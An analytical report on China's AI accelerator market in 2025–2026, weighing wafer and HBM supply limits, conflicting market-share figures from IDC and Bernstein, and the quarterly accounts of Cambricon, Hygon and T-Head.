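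SMIC doesn't publish how many wafers its advanced lines can process or what share of the dies work. By one estimate, only one in five of Cambricon's chips was usable in 2025. Raising that to two in five would double Cambricon's output from the same number of wafers. Packaging failures also reduce output, and can waste both good dies and scarce memory.

Huawei also needed more of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, just as Cambricon was trying to expand, because the Ascend 950 depends on SMIC much more than the 910C does. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, from stocks that Huawei had built up. Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 950, uses SMIC's N+3 process, while Cambricon's, the Siyuan 590, uses N+2. That may ease the competition a little, but the two processes probably need many of the same machines.

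A foundry short of capacity has good reasons to serve Huawei first, because Huawei places the largest orders and Beijing regards it as central to China's plans for self-sufficiency. Hygon also has to divide its factory capacity between server processors and its DCU accelerators. If it can't get more wafers, it can make more DCUs only by making fewer processors, which already have a secure market.

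### High-bandwidth memory

Memory was probably an even tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before new US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. After that, vendors will depend on smuggled HBM and on Chinese producers, chiefly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker.

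The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Getting from a new memory wafer to a finished accelerator takes about five months, so wafers that CXMT started after July 2026 would add little to that year's sales.

Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's production in 2026 shows how little Chinese HBM there was:

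| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's model assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all the output of XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. That would supply 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, only 16% of Huawei's chips.

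The quarter of CXMT's output that Huawei leaves would then be enough for about 70,000 cards with 96 gigabytes each, or 85,000 with the Siyuan 590's 80 gigabytes. Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin, Biren and the rest would have to share that, and T-Head alone shipped 265,000 cards in 2025. Epoch AI's 75% is an assumption, but if Huawei took only 65%, the others would still have enough for only about 100,000 cards with 96 gigabytes each, less than half of T-Head's 2025 shipments.

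The smaller vendors must therefore have relied mostly on foreign HBM or slower kinds of memory. T-Head's card uses HBM2e, the older type that made up most of Huawei's Samsung stockpile, so T-Head probably had foreign stocks of its own. A company that stocked up early could keep growing in 2026 even with little access to CXMT's memory, and Cambricon had greatly increased its inventories. A start-up with little cash before its stock-market listing had less chance to stock up.

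The other vendors could also use slower memory, as Huawei does in the 950PR, but they would have to design their chips for it from the start. Their memory supply should improve as CXMT grows. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls to 65% by 2028, which would leave the other vendors with nearly five times as many HBM wafers a month as at the end of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2026

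Forecasters differed on how far Chinese vendors would get within these limits, partly because they were measuring different things.

| Forecaster | Reported by | What the figure measures | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, April | DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) | High-end cloud accelerators shipped by Chinese vendors | 2.123 million |
| TrendForce, June | Deng | Chinese chips, including in-house ones, as a share of the AI server market | 79% |
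| TrendForce, August | Tom's Hardware | Chinese accelerators as a share of the domestic market | 90% |
| Morgan Stanley | Wccftech | Chinese suppliers' sales | about $21 billion |
| Financial Times | Wccftech | Growth in Huawei's AI chip sales | at least 60% |

The last row is the source of the mistaken claim that Huawei would have 60% of the market.

TrendForce's forecast of the foreign share fell from 21% to 10% in less than two months. TrendForce may have lost confidence that the H200 would reach China in large numbers. The August forecast also seems to cover high-end chips, which exclude the less powerful Nvidia cards still on sale in China, so part of the 11-point drop may come from a change in what TrendForce counted. Tom's Hardware questioned whether Chinese vendors could ship enough accelerators to meet demand, which they could fail to do even with 90% of sales.

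In August, TrendForce expected Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, compared with 136% in the DIGITIMES forecast. DIGITIMES's figures imply shipments of roughly 900,000 units in 2025. Growth of 83% from that base would give about 1.65 million units in 2026, nearly half a million fewer than DIGITIMES expected. That difference is larger than T-Head's and Cambricon's combined shipments in 2025.

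The forecasts give only a rough idea of sales by vendors other than Huawei. If Huawei produced the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates, and all of them counted towards the DIGITIMES total, the others would ship about 620,000. If Huawei had only slightly more than half of that total, the low end of what DIGITIMES expected, the others would ship about a million. In dollar terms, subtracting Huawei's $12 billion target from Morgan Stanley's $21 billion leaves $9 billion, compared with about $7 billion in Bernstein's forecast. Morgan Stanley also expected the whole market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86%.

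### Training and inference

Nvidia was still the first choice for training the largest models in July, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Training is harder to move to new chips than inference because all the chips must combine their results before starting the next step. One slow chip can delay all the others, and a fault can stop the run, whereas a fault during inference affects only a few users.

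DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia and Huawei both had software ready for the later DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release, Wccftech reports. Huawei's software made it easier to run the finished model on Ascend chips, but doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

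Some training on Chinese chips succeeds. The Beijing company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend hardware. Among the other vendors, Kunlunxin perhaps has the strongest claim that its chips can train large models, because Baidu says its cluster of 30,000 P800s can do so. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 works best in much smaller clusters.

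Purchases also point to Nvidia's lead. Chinese internet companies bought H200s when Beijing let them, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI laboratories still turn to Nvidia when they can. 10,000 H200s provide about as much arithmetic speed as 20,000 Ascend 950s, and their software is more mature. The same companies could use domestic chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, so vendors such as T-Head and Cambricon could gain many points of market share without taking over much of the training work.

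Chinese companies also train models on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Those chips don't normally count as part of China's market, so Nvidia's share of that market understates how much Chinese developers depend on its chips. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne. If it refuses many of these licences, Chinese developers will have to do more of their training at home, on domestic chips or the Nvidia chips they already own.

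## October 2026: two sets of market shares that disagree

Two accounts of China's accelerator market published in October 2026 disagree. Chinese reports on 3 and 8 October put Huawei's share at 50% and Nvidia's at 8%. They credited the figures partly to Huawei, but Huawei does not seem to have provided them. On 13 October Reuters published IDC's count of shipments from January to June, which put Nvidia at 34% and Huawei at 28%. Price alone cannot explain the gap between the two figures for Nvidia. IDC's figures also imply that Nvidia's rivals other than Huawei, including AMD, together added more units than Huawei did over the previous year.

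### What Huawei said about its share

At Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai, an international journalist asked Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, for data on Huawei's market share in China. Xu answered on 17 September that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that "based on the data we have collected, Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA". *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), Huawei's English summary of the session, quotes him.

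In the Chinese transcript in 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026), Xu says Ascend should already have passed Nvidia on the data Huawei can count. His word, 应该, means "should" or "probably". The English summary and Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) leave out that hedge. None of these accounts quotes a percentage from Xu. He also didn't specify whether he meant chips or money, which months he had in mind, or which Nvidia products Huawei can count.

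The percentages appeared on 3 October in a report by the technology site Kuai Keji, which ifeng carried. The report put the 50% and 8% next to Xu's remark and attributed them to unnamed institutions and to data released at Huawei Connect. A second Kuai Keji report, which ifeng carried on 8 October, put "50% against 8%" in its headline and changed Xu's claim about market share into one about how popular Huawei's accelerators were.

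Huawei probably wasn't the source. A journalist had asked Xu for this kind of figure, and he declined to give one. The two numbers are also identical to Bernstein's forecast from the previous December. Most likely, a writer combined Xu's remark with the old forecast and presented both as news, though somebody may have shown the numbers at the conference.

Xu said Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 systems that each link 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, according to a longer Chinese version of the session, 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Those systems contain at least 384,000 chips. IDC counted about 1.38 million Huawei accelerators in China in the 18 months to June 2026, so the systems could account for more than a quarter of that total if nearly all of them stayed in the country.

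### IDC's count for the first half of 2026

*2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the fullest account of the Reuters report. IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Reuters gave unit figures only for Nvidia and Huawei, so the others in the table are calculated from their rounded shares. Each of those four could be off by about 10,000 either way, and the last row by up to 40,000.

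| Vendor | Units, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | about 377,000 | 19% |

Nvidia shipped 106,000 more units than Huawei, which seems to contradict Xu. But he was speaking in September, and Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia during the summer. Huawei may also have had more revenue than Nvidia even in the first half. At an average Huawei price of about $8,000, this would be true if Nvidia's cards sold for less than about $6,700 on average. Xu's data may also leave out Nvidia chips that reached China through smugglers or other countries.

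IDC divides the 2.008 million units into 991,000 GPUs, 26% fewer than a year earlier, and 1.016 million accelerators of other types, almost 80% more. The other types outnumbered GPUs for the first time. Government agencies, internet companies and telecom operators were using these non-GPU accelerators, according to 劉.

Radar Digital and 劉 both write that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 95% of the non-GPU accelerators, but the four companies' units in the table come to about 893,000, or 88%. Correcting for rounding in the three smaller companies' shares could raise the total to 91% at most. The 95% may measure something else, such as sales value, or cover a slightly different set of products. The four companies clearly dominate this class, but other vendors probably have around a tenth of it.

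### Who gained what Nvidia lost

The growth rates imply IDC's figures for a year earlier. Nvidia's 678,000 units were a 44% drop, so it must have shipped about 1.21 million (678,000 ÷ 0.56) in the first half of 2025. The same method gives about 1.34 million for all GPUs and 566,000 for the other types. Huawei's figure was just over 300,000.

| Type of accelerator | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
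|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 1,211,000 | 678,000 | −533,000 |
| Other vendors' GPUs | about 128,000 | 313,000 | about +185,000 |
| Huawei | about 305,000 | 572,000 | about +267,000 |
| Other non-GPU accelerators | about 261,000 | 444,000 | about +183,000 |
| Total | about 1,905,000 | 2,008,000 | about +103,000 |

The market grew by only about 5%, so a loss at Nvidia offset most of the growth at other companies. Huawei accounted for about 267,000 of the extra units and everyone else for about 368,000, or 58%, although reports of the count focused on Huawei closing the gap with Nvidia.

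The number of GPUs from companies other than Nvidia grew fastest, to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The multiple could be anywhere from 2.1 to 2.9, because it depends on the difference between two large estimates and the growth rates are rounded. The increase also looks larger because the starting point was low, since the US government had restricted AMD's MI308 in April 2025. Even so, it is large enough to show that some Chinese buyers who moved away from Nvidia still chose GPUs, either AMD's or Chinese ones that can run converted CUDA programs.

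Comparing the first half of 2026 with all of 2025 gives a similar result. Nvidia's share fell by 21 points, from 55% to 34%. Huawei gained about 8 points, and T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together gained 4 to 5. The combined share of all other vendors rose from about 10% to 19%, a gain about as large as Huawei's.

But a full-year figure doesn't show how much the market changed during 2025. Subtracting the first-half estimates from IDC's full-year totals gives figures for the second half.

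| Vendor | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million (64%) | 0.99 million (47%) | 0.68 million (34%) |
| Huawei | 0.31 million (16%) | 0.51 million (24%) | 0.57 million (28%) |
| All others | 0.39 million (20%) | 0.61 million (29%) | 0.76 million (38%) |

These are estimates, because IDC may have revised its 2025 figures between the two reports. Press accounts also describe the 2025 units as cards and some of the 2026 units as chips. But the growth rates fit the older totals well, so IDC probably counted the same way both times.

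Nvidia's market share fell by 17 percentage points from the first half of 2025 to the second, and by another 13 in the first half of 2026. Most of Huawei's growth came in the second half of 2025, when its shipments rose by about two-thirds. In the first half of 2026 they rose by only about 13%, compared with 24% for the other vendors. Xu acknowledged at the conference that Huawei was short of chips. The Ascend 950PR was available only in modest numbers, and large-scale supply of the 950DT was due at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

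Growth varied among the four named vendors behind Huawei. The table compares each vendor's shipments with half of IDC's 2025 count for that vendor.

| Vendor | Average per half-year, 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 132,500 | about 141,000 | about 6% |
| Cambricon | 58,000 | about 100,000 | about 73% |
| Hygon | about 41,500 | about 60,000 | about 45% |
| Kunlunxin | 58,000 | about 80,000 | about 38% |

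T-Head kept its place mainly because it had started far ahead. In 2025 it shipped 2.3 times as many units as Cambricon, but in the first half of 2026 it shipped only about 1.4 times as many. T-Head may have been running short of foreign HBM for its card. Cambricon had spent much of 2025 building up an inventory of materials, and its rising shipments suggest that it was turning them into finished products.

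### The vendors without a published share

About 377,000 units, 19% of the total, came from vendors whose shares the press reports don't give. About 253,000 of these were GPUs (the 991,000 GPUs minus Nvidia's and Hygon's), which must have come mainly from AMD, MetaX, Moore Threads, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren. The other 123,000 or so were non-GPU accelerators. Enflame probably made many of these, and other internet companies may have designed some for their own use.

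AMD could account for a large part of the 253,000 GPUs. Bernstein forecast $3.0 billion of Chinese sales for AMD in 2026, or $1.5 billion per half-year. At an assumed $12,000 each, about the price of an H20, that would be 125,000 GPUs, nearly as many as T-Head shipped. The Chinese GPU start-ups would then have shipped about 128,000. If AMD instead only kept up its 2025 pace of 80,000 per half-year, the start-ups shipped about 173,000, more than Cambricon and Hygon combined.

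Chinese vendors had about 54% of shipments if AMD made all 253,000 GPUs and about 66% if it made none, assuming that the unnamed non-GPU accelerators were Chinese. Either way, their share rose from 41% in 2025 to a majority.

Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more units than they had a year earlier, as TechNode also reported. The press accounts don't name the two that shipped fewer. They were probably small vendors, since all five large ones shipped more than their 2025 average.

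### Why T-Head leads in units and Cambricon in money

IDC and Bernstein rank the same four Chinese vendors differently. T-Head is first in IDC's count and third in Bernstein's forecast, while Hygon is last in IDC's and second in Bernstein's. The last column of the table is half of Bernstein's 2026 sales forecast divided by IDC's unit count for the first half of the year. It shows the average revenue per unit needed for both sources to be right, if sales were even over the year.

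| Vendor | IDC: share of units, first half of 2026 | Bernstein: share of sales, forecast for 2026 | Revenue per unit needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 7% | 5% | $4,300 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 9% | $10,500 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | 3% | $4,400 |
| Hygon | 3% | 8% (with Sugon) | $16,600 |

T-Head shipped about 1.4 times as many units as Cambricon, so Cambricon leads in revenue only if it earns more than 1.4 times as much per unit. Because IDC's shares are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7. Available estimates put the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at no less than twice that of T-Head's card, so it is reasonable that Cambricon could charge that much more per unit. However, T-Head's card has more memory, which adds to its value for inference.

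Alibaba is both T-Head's owner and its main customer, so there is no market price to settle where T-Head ranks by value. An analyst could rank it first by value as well if its cards were priced at what Alibaba would otherwise have paid for imported ones, but might rank it last if only outside sales were counted.

Kunlunxin also supplies its parent company, but the two sources agree well on its sales. They match if it averages $4,400 per unit, which is close to the 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) implied by its expected 2025 revenue. Cambricon would need to average $10,500, about a third more than its 2025 average of $7,700. It could reach that price by selling fewer of its small, cheap chips, or it could sell more units in the second half than in the first.

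Hygon's position in Bernstein's ranking is the least convincing of the four. Its K100-AI is unlikely to sell for $16,600, so Bernstein's figure probably includes some of Sugon's servers or Hygon's ordinary processors. At Cambricon's 2025 average price of $7,700, Hygon's 60,000 accelerators would be worth about $460 million in the half-year. Doubling that gives $920 million for the year, which would put Hygon behind both Cambricon and T-Head.

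The two sources support different claims about second place. T-Head supplied more accelerators than any other Chinese company except Huawei. Among companies that mainly sell to outside customers, Cambricon led Hygon in units and very probably in accelerator revenue.

### Can price explain Nvidia's 34% and 8%?

The disagreement over Nvidia is much harder to resolve. Bernstein expected Nvidia's sales to total $2.0 billion for all of 2026. Even if Nvidia sold nothing beyond the 678,000 units from the first half, the average price would be less than $3,000 per unit. If it sold the same number again in the second half, the average would be about $1,500. Both figures are far below the price of an H20, which was roughly $12,000 to $15,000.

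The other vendors' figures don't have this problem. Bernstein expected them to sell $22.2 billion in 2026. Dividing half of that by the 1.33 million units IDC counted for them gives about $8,300 per unit, which is close to the estimated average for Huawei and a little above Cambricon's for 2025. The two sources therefore broadly agree on the size of the market outside Nvidia.

The next table shows what Nvidia's share of sales would have been at different average prices, with the other vendors selling $11.1 billion in the half-year.

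| Nvidia's average price | Nvidia's sales in the half-year | Nvidia's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1.0 billion | 8% |
| $5,000 | $3.4 billion | 23% |
| $8,000 | $5.4 billion | 33% |
| $12,000 | $8.1 billion | 42% |

Cheap cards could make Nvidia's share of sales lower than its share of units, but their average price would have to be extremely low for the sales share to be 8%, and a few expensive chips would make that impossible. If one in ten of the 678,000 units were a B300, at roughly $40,000 each, those alone would be worth $2.7 billion, more than Bernstein forecast for all Nvidia products for the year. 凤凰网 noted that IDC didn't specify whether it counted any B300s.

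### Timing, scope and forecast error

The different periods explain some of the gap. IDC expected total shipments in China to grow by 19% in 2026, to about 4.8 million units. That leaves about 2.8 million for the second half, 38% more than in the first. If Nvidia had shipped nothing after June, its 678,000 units would have been 14% of the year's total. Timing could therefore lower Nvidia's share from 34% to 14% in the most extreme case. A share of 8% would also require a difference in price or in what each source counts.

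IDC expected something less extreme. It forecast that GPU shipments would fall by 9% over the whole year, after falling by 26% in the first half. To meet that forecast, vendors would have to ship about 1.3 to 1.5 million GPUs in the second half, at least a third more than in the first. The range depends on how many of the small vendors' cards are GPUs. AMD and the Chinese GPU companies could supply some of the increase, but Nvidia would probably have to ship more cards too. Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping H200s makes the forecast look too high, unless sales of its weaker cards grew.

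Huawei's 50% share of sales is also hard to reconcile with its share of units. Its forecast revenue rested on orders for the 950PR, which had only recently entered mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei should therefore do much better in the second half of the year. But even if it sold all 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expected it to make, and sold them all in China, it would have only about 31% of the units in IDC's forecast for the year. To reach 50% of sales, its average price would have to be about 1.6 times the market's. That is possible if the market contains many cheap Nvidia cards. Huawei also sells complete systems, which could add to its revenue per chip if an analyst includes the cabinets and the connections between chips.

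Differences in what the two sources count probably explain most of the gap. Nvidia sold almost no H20s in the second half of 2025, yet an estimate based on IDC's two reports puts its shipments in those months at about 990,000 units. In the first half of 2026 it officially shipped no H200s, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia units. Most of these were presumably the same mix of weaker cards, existing stock and indirect imports as in 2025. An analyst who counts only the accelerators that Nvidia can sell directly to Chinese cloud companies could leave out nearly all of them. If Nvidia and the other vendors had the same average price, and Bernstein covered all the other vendors' units, its 8% share for Nvidia would equal about 116,000 units. Bernstein would then have excluded 83% of the units IDC counted for Nvidia.

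Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia was also too low in dollars, since licensed Hopper sales alone exceeded it, at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. If every other vendor sold what Bernstein expected, that $2.4 billion would give Nvidia about 10% of the market. The forecast share of 8% may therefore be nearly right for licensed, high-end Nvidia chips, but it greatly understates how many Nvidia accelerators of all kinds reached Chinese data centres.

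## Company accounts for 2026 set against the share figures

Cambricon's accounts for 2026 come close to Bernstein's forecast of its sales and are consistent with IDC's count of its chips. The other vendors are harder to check because Hygon combines accelerators and ordinary server processors in one revenue figure, while T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to larger companies that disclose little about them. Still, the figures these vendors have released suggest that Bernstein's forecast was too low for T-Head and much too high for AMD.

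### Cambricon's sales

Cambricon's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.53 billion yuan, 104% more than a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing, *2026年第三季度报告* (寒武纪, 2026). The table's first-quarter figures come from *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026), and its second-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the first and third quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit (billion yuan) |
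|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2.89 | 160% | about 1.0 |
| April–June | about 3.11 | about 76% | about 1.3 |
| July–September | 3.53 | 104% | 1.40 |
| Nine months | 9.53 | 107% | 3.71 |

Cambricon's revenue rose by about half between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then by 7% and 14% in the next two quarters. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was nearly 50% higher than for the whole of 2025.

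If Cambricon's fourth-quarter revenue only equals its third, its revenue for the year will be about 13.1 billion yuan, or $1.96 billion at the rate of 6.66 yuan to the dollar used in Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Bernstein's forecast of $2.1 billion would then be about 7% too high, a small error for a company whose revenue has doubled in a year.

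Part of this accuracy is due to the exchange rate. A dollar was worth about 7.1 yuan when Bernstein made its forecast, so $2.1 billion was about 15 billion yuan. Cambricon would fall about 13% short of that. It could still reach $2.1 billion at the newer rate with fourth-quarter revenue of about 4.5 billion yuan, 26% more than in the third quarter.

The accounts also support IDC's count of chips. Cambricon's revenue in the first half was 6.0 billion yuan, and IDC's 5% share works out at about 100,000 units, so each chip brought in about 60,000 yuan. The 2025 average, based on the company's own sales figures, was 55,000 yuan. A small rise is plausible for a company selling more of its best chip.

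At 60,000 yuan each, Cambricon would have to sell about 218,000 units in 2026 to bring in revenue of 13.1 billion yuan. That is nearly twice the 2025 total but far below the 500,000-unit target Peddie reports. Selling 500,000 units for the same revenue would mean an average price of about 26,000 yuan, less than half the 2025 price.

It isn't clear how much Cambricon still depends on ByteDance. Peddie cites a Caixin report that ByteDance had ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s in advance, nearly a year's output at the 2026 rate. Peddie also writes that one customer provided roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of 2025. That would be about 2.3 billion yuan, but according to the annual report, the largest customer's purchases for all of 2025 were 1.70 billion. The 80% figure may be for 2024.

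### Cambricon's inventories

Cambricon held inventories of 11.66 billion yuan at the end of September, up from 4.94 billion at the start of the year. It had also paid suppliers 3.04 billion yuan in advance, about four times as much as nine months earlier. 李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*, suggests that both increases may come from stockpiling and supply arrangements.

A large stockpile makes sense for a company that can't count on getting wafers and memory when it needs them. Memory has also become more expensive. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue at the Chinese memory maker CXMT rose 613% in a year, partly because prices rose during a shortage. Cambricon may have saved money by buying early.

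The 11.66 billion yuan of inventories could support about 23 billion yuan of sales if materials and manufacturing make up half of a chip's selling price. That would be more than six quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The actual amount would depend on how much work the parts still needed. Cambricon's earlier stockpiling is some evidence that stock can turn into sales, because its inventories nearly tripled in 2025 and its revenue then jumped in early 2026.

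But Cambricon may also be holding parts that it can't finish because it lacks memory or packaging capacity. If a new chip replaces the Siyuan 590 before Cambricon has used them up, the parts will lose value and the company may have to write some of them off.

Customers' deposits give little assurance that they will buy these chips. Cambricon's contract liabilities, mainly payments for goods it has yet to deliver, were only 141 million yuan, about 1% of its inventories. But large internet companies may place firm orders without paying in advance, so small deposits don't prove that orders are lacking.

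Suppliers are financing much of Cambricon's stockpile. The company's unpaid bills to them rose by 5.7 billion yuan in nine months, equal to 63% of the increase in its inventories and advance payments. That is how its operations still generated 228 million yuan of cash over the period, despite an outflow of 84 million in the third quarter. Cambricon now owes suppliers 6.8 billion yuan but has only 4.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it must pay them even if its chips sell slowly.

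Preparation for growth is the more likely explanation, because Cambricon aims for total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan in 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai Global. With about 13 billion in 2026, it would have to slightly more than double its revenue in each of the next two years, to about 28 billion and then 59 billion. The current stock could supply most of the 2027 sales but only a small part of those in 2028.

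### Hygon's processors and accelerators

Hygon has more revenue than Cambricon. It took in 5.86 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 45%, and 14.95 billion in the first nine months, up 58%, according to 海光信息's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Its nine-month net profit was 2.85 billion yuan, less than Cambricon's, partly because it spent 30% of its revenue on research.

If Hygon repeats its third-quarter revenue in the fourth, it will take in about 20.8 billion yuan ($3.1 billion) for the year. That is well above Bernstein's forecast of $2.0 billion for Hygon with Sugon, but much of the revenue comes from ordinary server processors, which run general software such as operating systems and databases and can be bought without accelerators. Counting all of Hygon's revenue as accelerator sales would put the company far ahead of Cambricon when it may well be behind.

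IDC's unit count allows a rough split of revenue between Hygon's two businesses. IDC gives Hygon a 3% share, or about 60,000 DCUs, in the first half of 2026, when the company's revenue was 9.10 billion yuan. The table shows how much revenue those DCUs would contribute at three assumed prices. The last column applies the same proportion to estimated full-year revenue.

| Assumed revenue per DCU (yuan) | DCU revenue, first half (billion yuan) | Part of Hygon's revenue | DCU revenue, 2026 ($ billion) |
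|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 3.6 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 66% | 2.1 |

The middle row uses Cambricon's average for the first half. The bottom row roughly matches Bernstein's forecast but requires an unlikely price for Hygon's cards. A figure near $1.2 billion is more reasonable, although it would change if IDC missed some DCUs or if Hygon's product mix shifted in the second half.

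Growth in AI doesn't reveal the split either, because AI also creates demand for ordinary processors. A software agent that plans a task, calls other programs and checks their results does much of that work on the server's main processor. In the self-published investment column *国产算力竞速，海光信息业绩稳增*, 任 (2026) expects this demand to benefit Hygon and puts the company's share of China's server processors at 15.2% in the first quarter, the largest of any Chinese supplier. The column is a weak source for the exact share, but Hygon's processor business is clearly substantial.

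Hygon's revenue growth fell from 67% in the first half to 45% in the third quarter. 中财网's *海光信息Q4业绩提速在即 新一代CPU DCU落地放量* (2026) attributes the slowdown to scarce high-bandwidth memory and late deliveries. Hygon's DCU accelerators need that memory, while its server processors use ordinary memory modules, which suggests that the shortage held back DCU sales. Third-quarter revenue would have been about 850 million yuan higher if it had kept growing at 67%. Lost sales of some 14,000 DCUs at 60,000 yuan each could explain the whole difference, though a stronger quarter a year earlier may account for some of it.

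Hygon has been stockpiling too. Its inventories rose from 6.41 billion to 8.92 billion yuan in nine months, and its advance payments doubled to 5.89 billion. *海光信息Q3营收同比增长45.46%，AI驱动高端芯片需求持续攀升* (张, 2026) reports that the company attributed the increases to planned sales and the need to secure supplies. As a result, Hygon's operations used 2.44 billion yuan of cash, and it borrowed more.

Hygon's shares fell steeply despite its revenue growth, according to Li (2026) in *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand*. The article's headline gives the fall as 51%. Cambricon's shares also fell during a broader sell-off in technology stocks, as investors worried about the returns from AI spending, according to Ge (2026) in *Chart of the Day*.

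### T-Head's deliveries and outside customers

T-Head may sell nearly as much as Cambricon. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told analysts in March 2026 that T-Head's annualised revenue was on the order of 10 billion yuan, according to Huxiu's *平头哥独立上市，阿里图什么？* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion, a quarter more than Bernstein forecast for 2026. Cambricon's first-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was 11.6 billion yuan.

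T-Head's figure needs more care than Cambricon's because it is annualised, meaning that revenue from a recent period is scaled up to a full year. It also covers the whole company, which makes server processors, network chips and storage controllers as well as accelerators. But T-Head's sales may have grown since March.

T-Head's delivery figures are higher than IDC's. Huxiu reports that Alibaba said T-Head had delivered 470,000 AI chips in total by February, and that T-Head gave a figure of 560,000 by April. The increase of 90,000 is 45,000 a month over about two months, or 30,000 a month if the period ran from the start of February to the end of April. Six months at these rates would give 180,000 to 270,000 chips, while IDC's 7% share implies about 141,000 for the first half.

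IDC's lower figure could be right if deliveries were unusually high that spring, or IDC may count a chip later than T-Head does, perhaps when a server containing it ships. The longer record suggests the same discrepancy. Subtracting IDC's 265,000 for 2025 and about 47,000 for January and February from T-Head's cumulative total would leave some 158,000 chips delivered before 2025. That is a lot for a line that, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia's China Offerings* (2026), finished its research and trials only in early 2023. If T-Head did deliver 180,000 to 270,000 chips in the first half, its share of units was 9% to 13%.

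Wu said in March that more than 60% of T-Head's chips in Alibaba Cloud served outside companies. Alibaba said in August that more than 650 external customers in over 20 industries had used Zhenwu chips through its cloud. These customers usually rent computing power or pay to use a model, while Alibaba Cloud obtains and runs the chips. The customers' use of the chips shows that they can do commercial work, but the payments go first to Alibaba's cloud business.

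Some reports have already blurred this distinction. 杨 (2026), in *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO*, writes that outside customers make up more than 60% of T-Head's customers, whereas Wu was describing the use of its chips. Neither version gives the share of T-Head's revenue that comes from outside Alibaba. Since the second quarter, Alibaba has reported T-Head and its cloud business as one segment, so its quarterly accounts don't show T-Head's sales.

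T-Head's planned stock-market listing should make the split clearer, because its public prospectus should break down its revenue and explain the prices it charges Alibaba. T-Head filed confidentially in Hong Kong on 11 September, and Alibaba disclosed the filing two months later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). It will remain a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). Reuters has reported that T-Head plans to list in 2027 and raise $2 billion to $3 billion.

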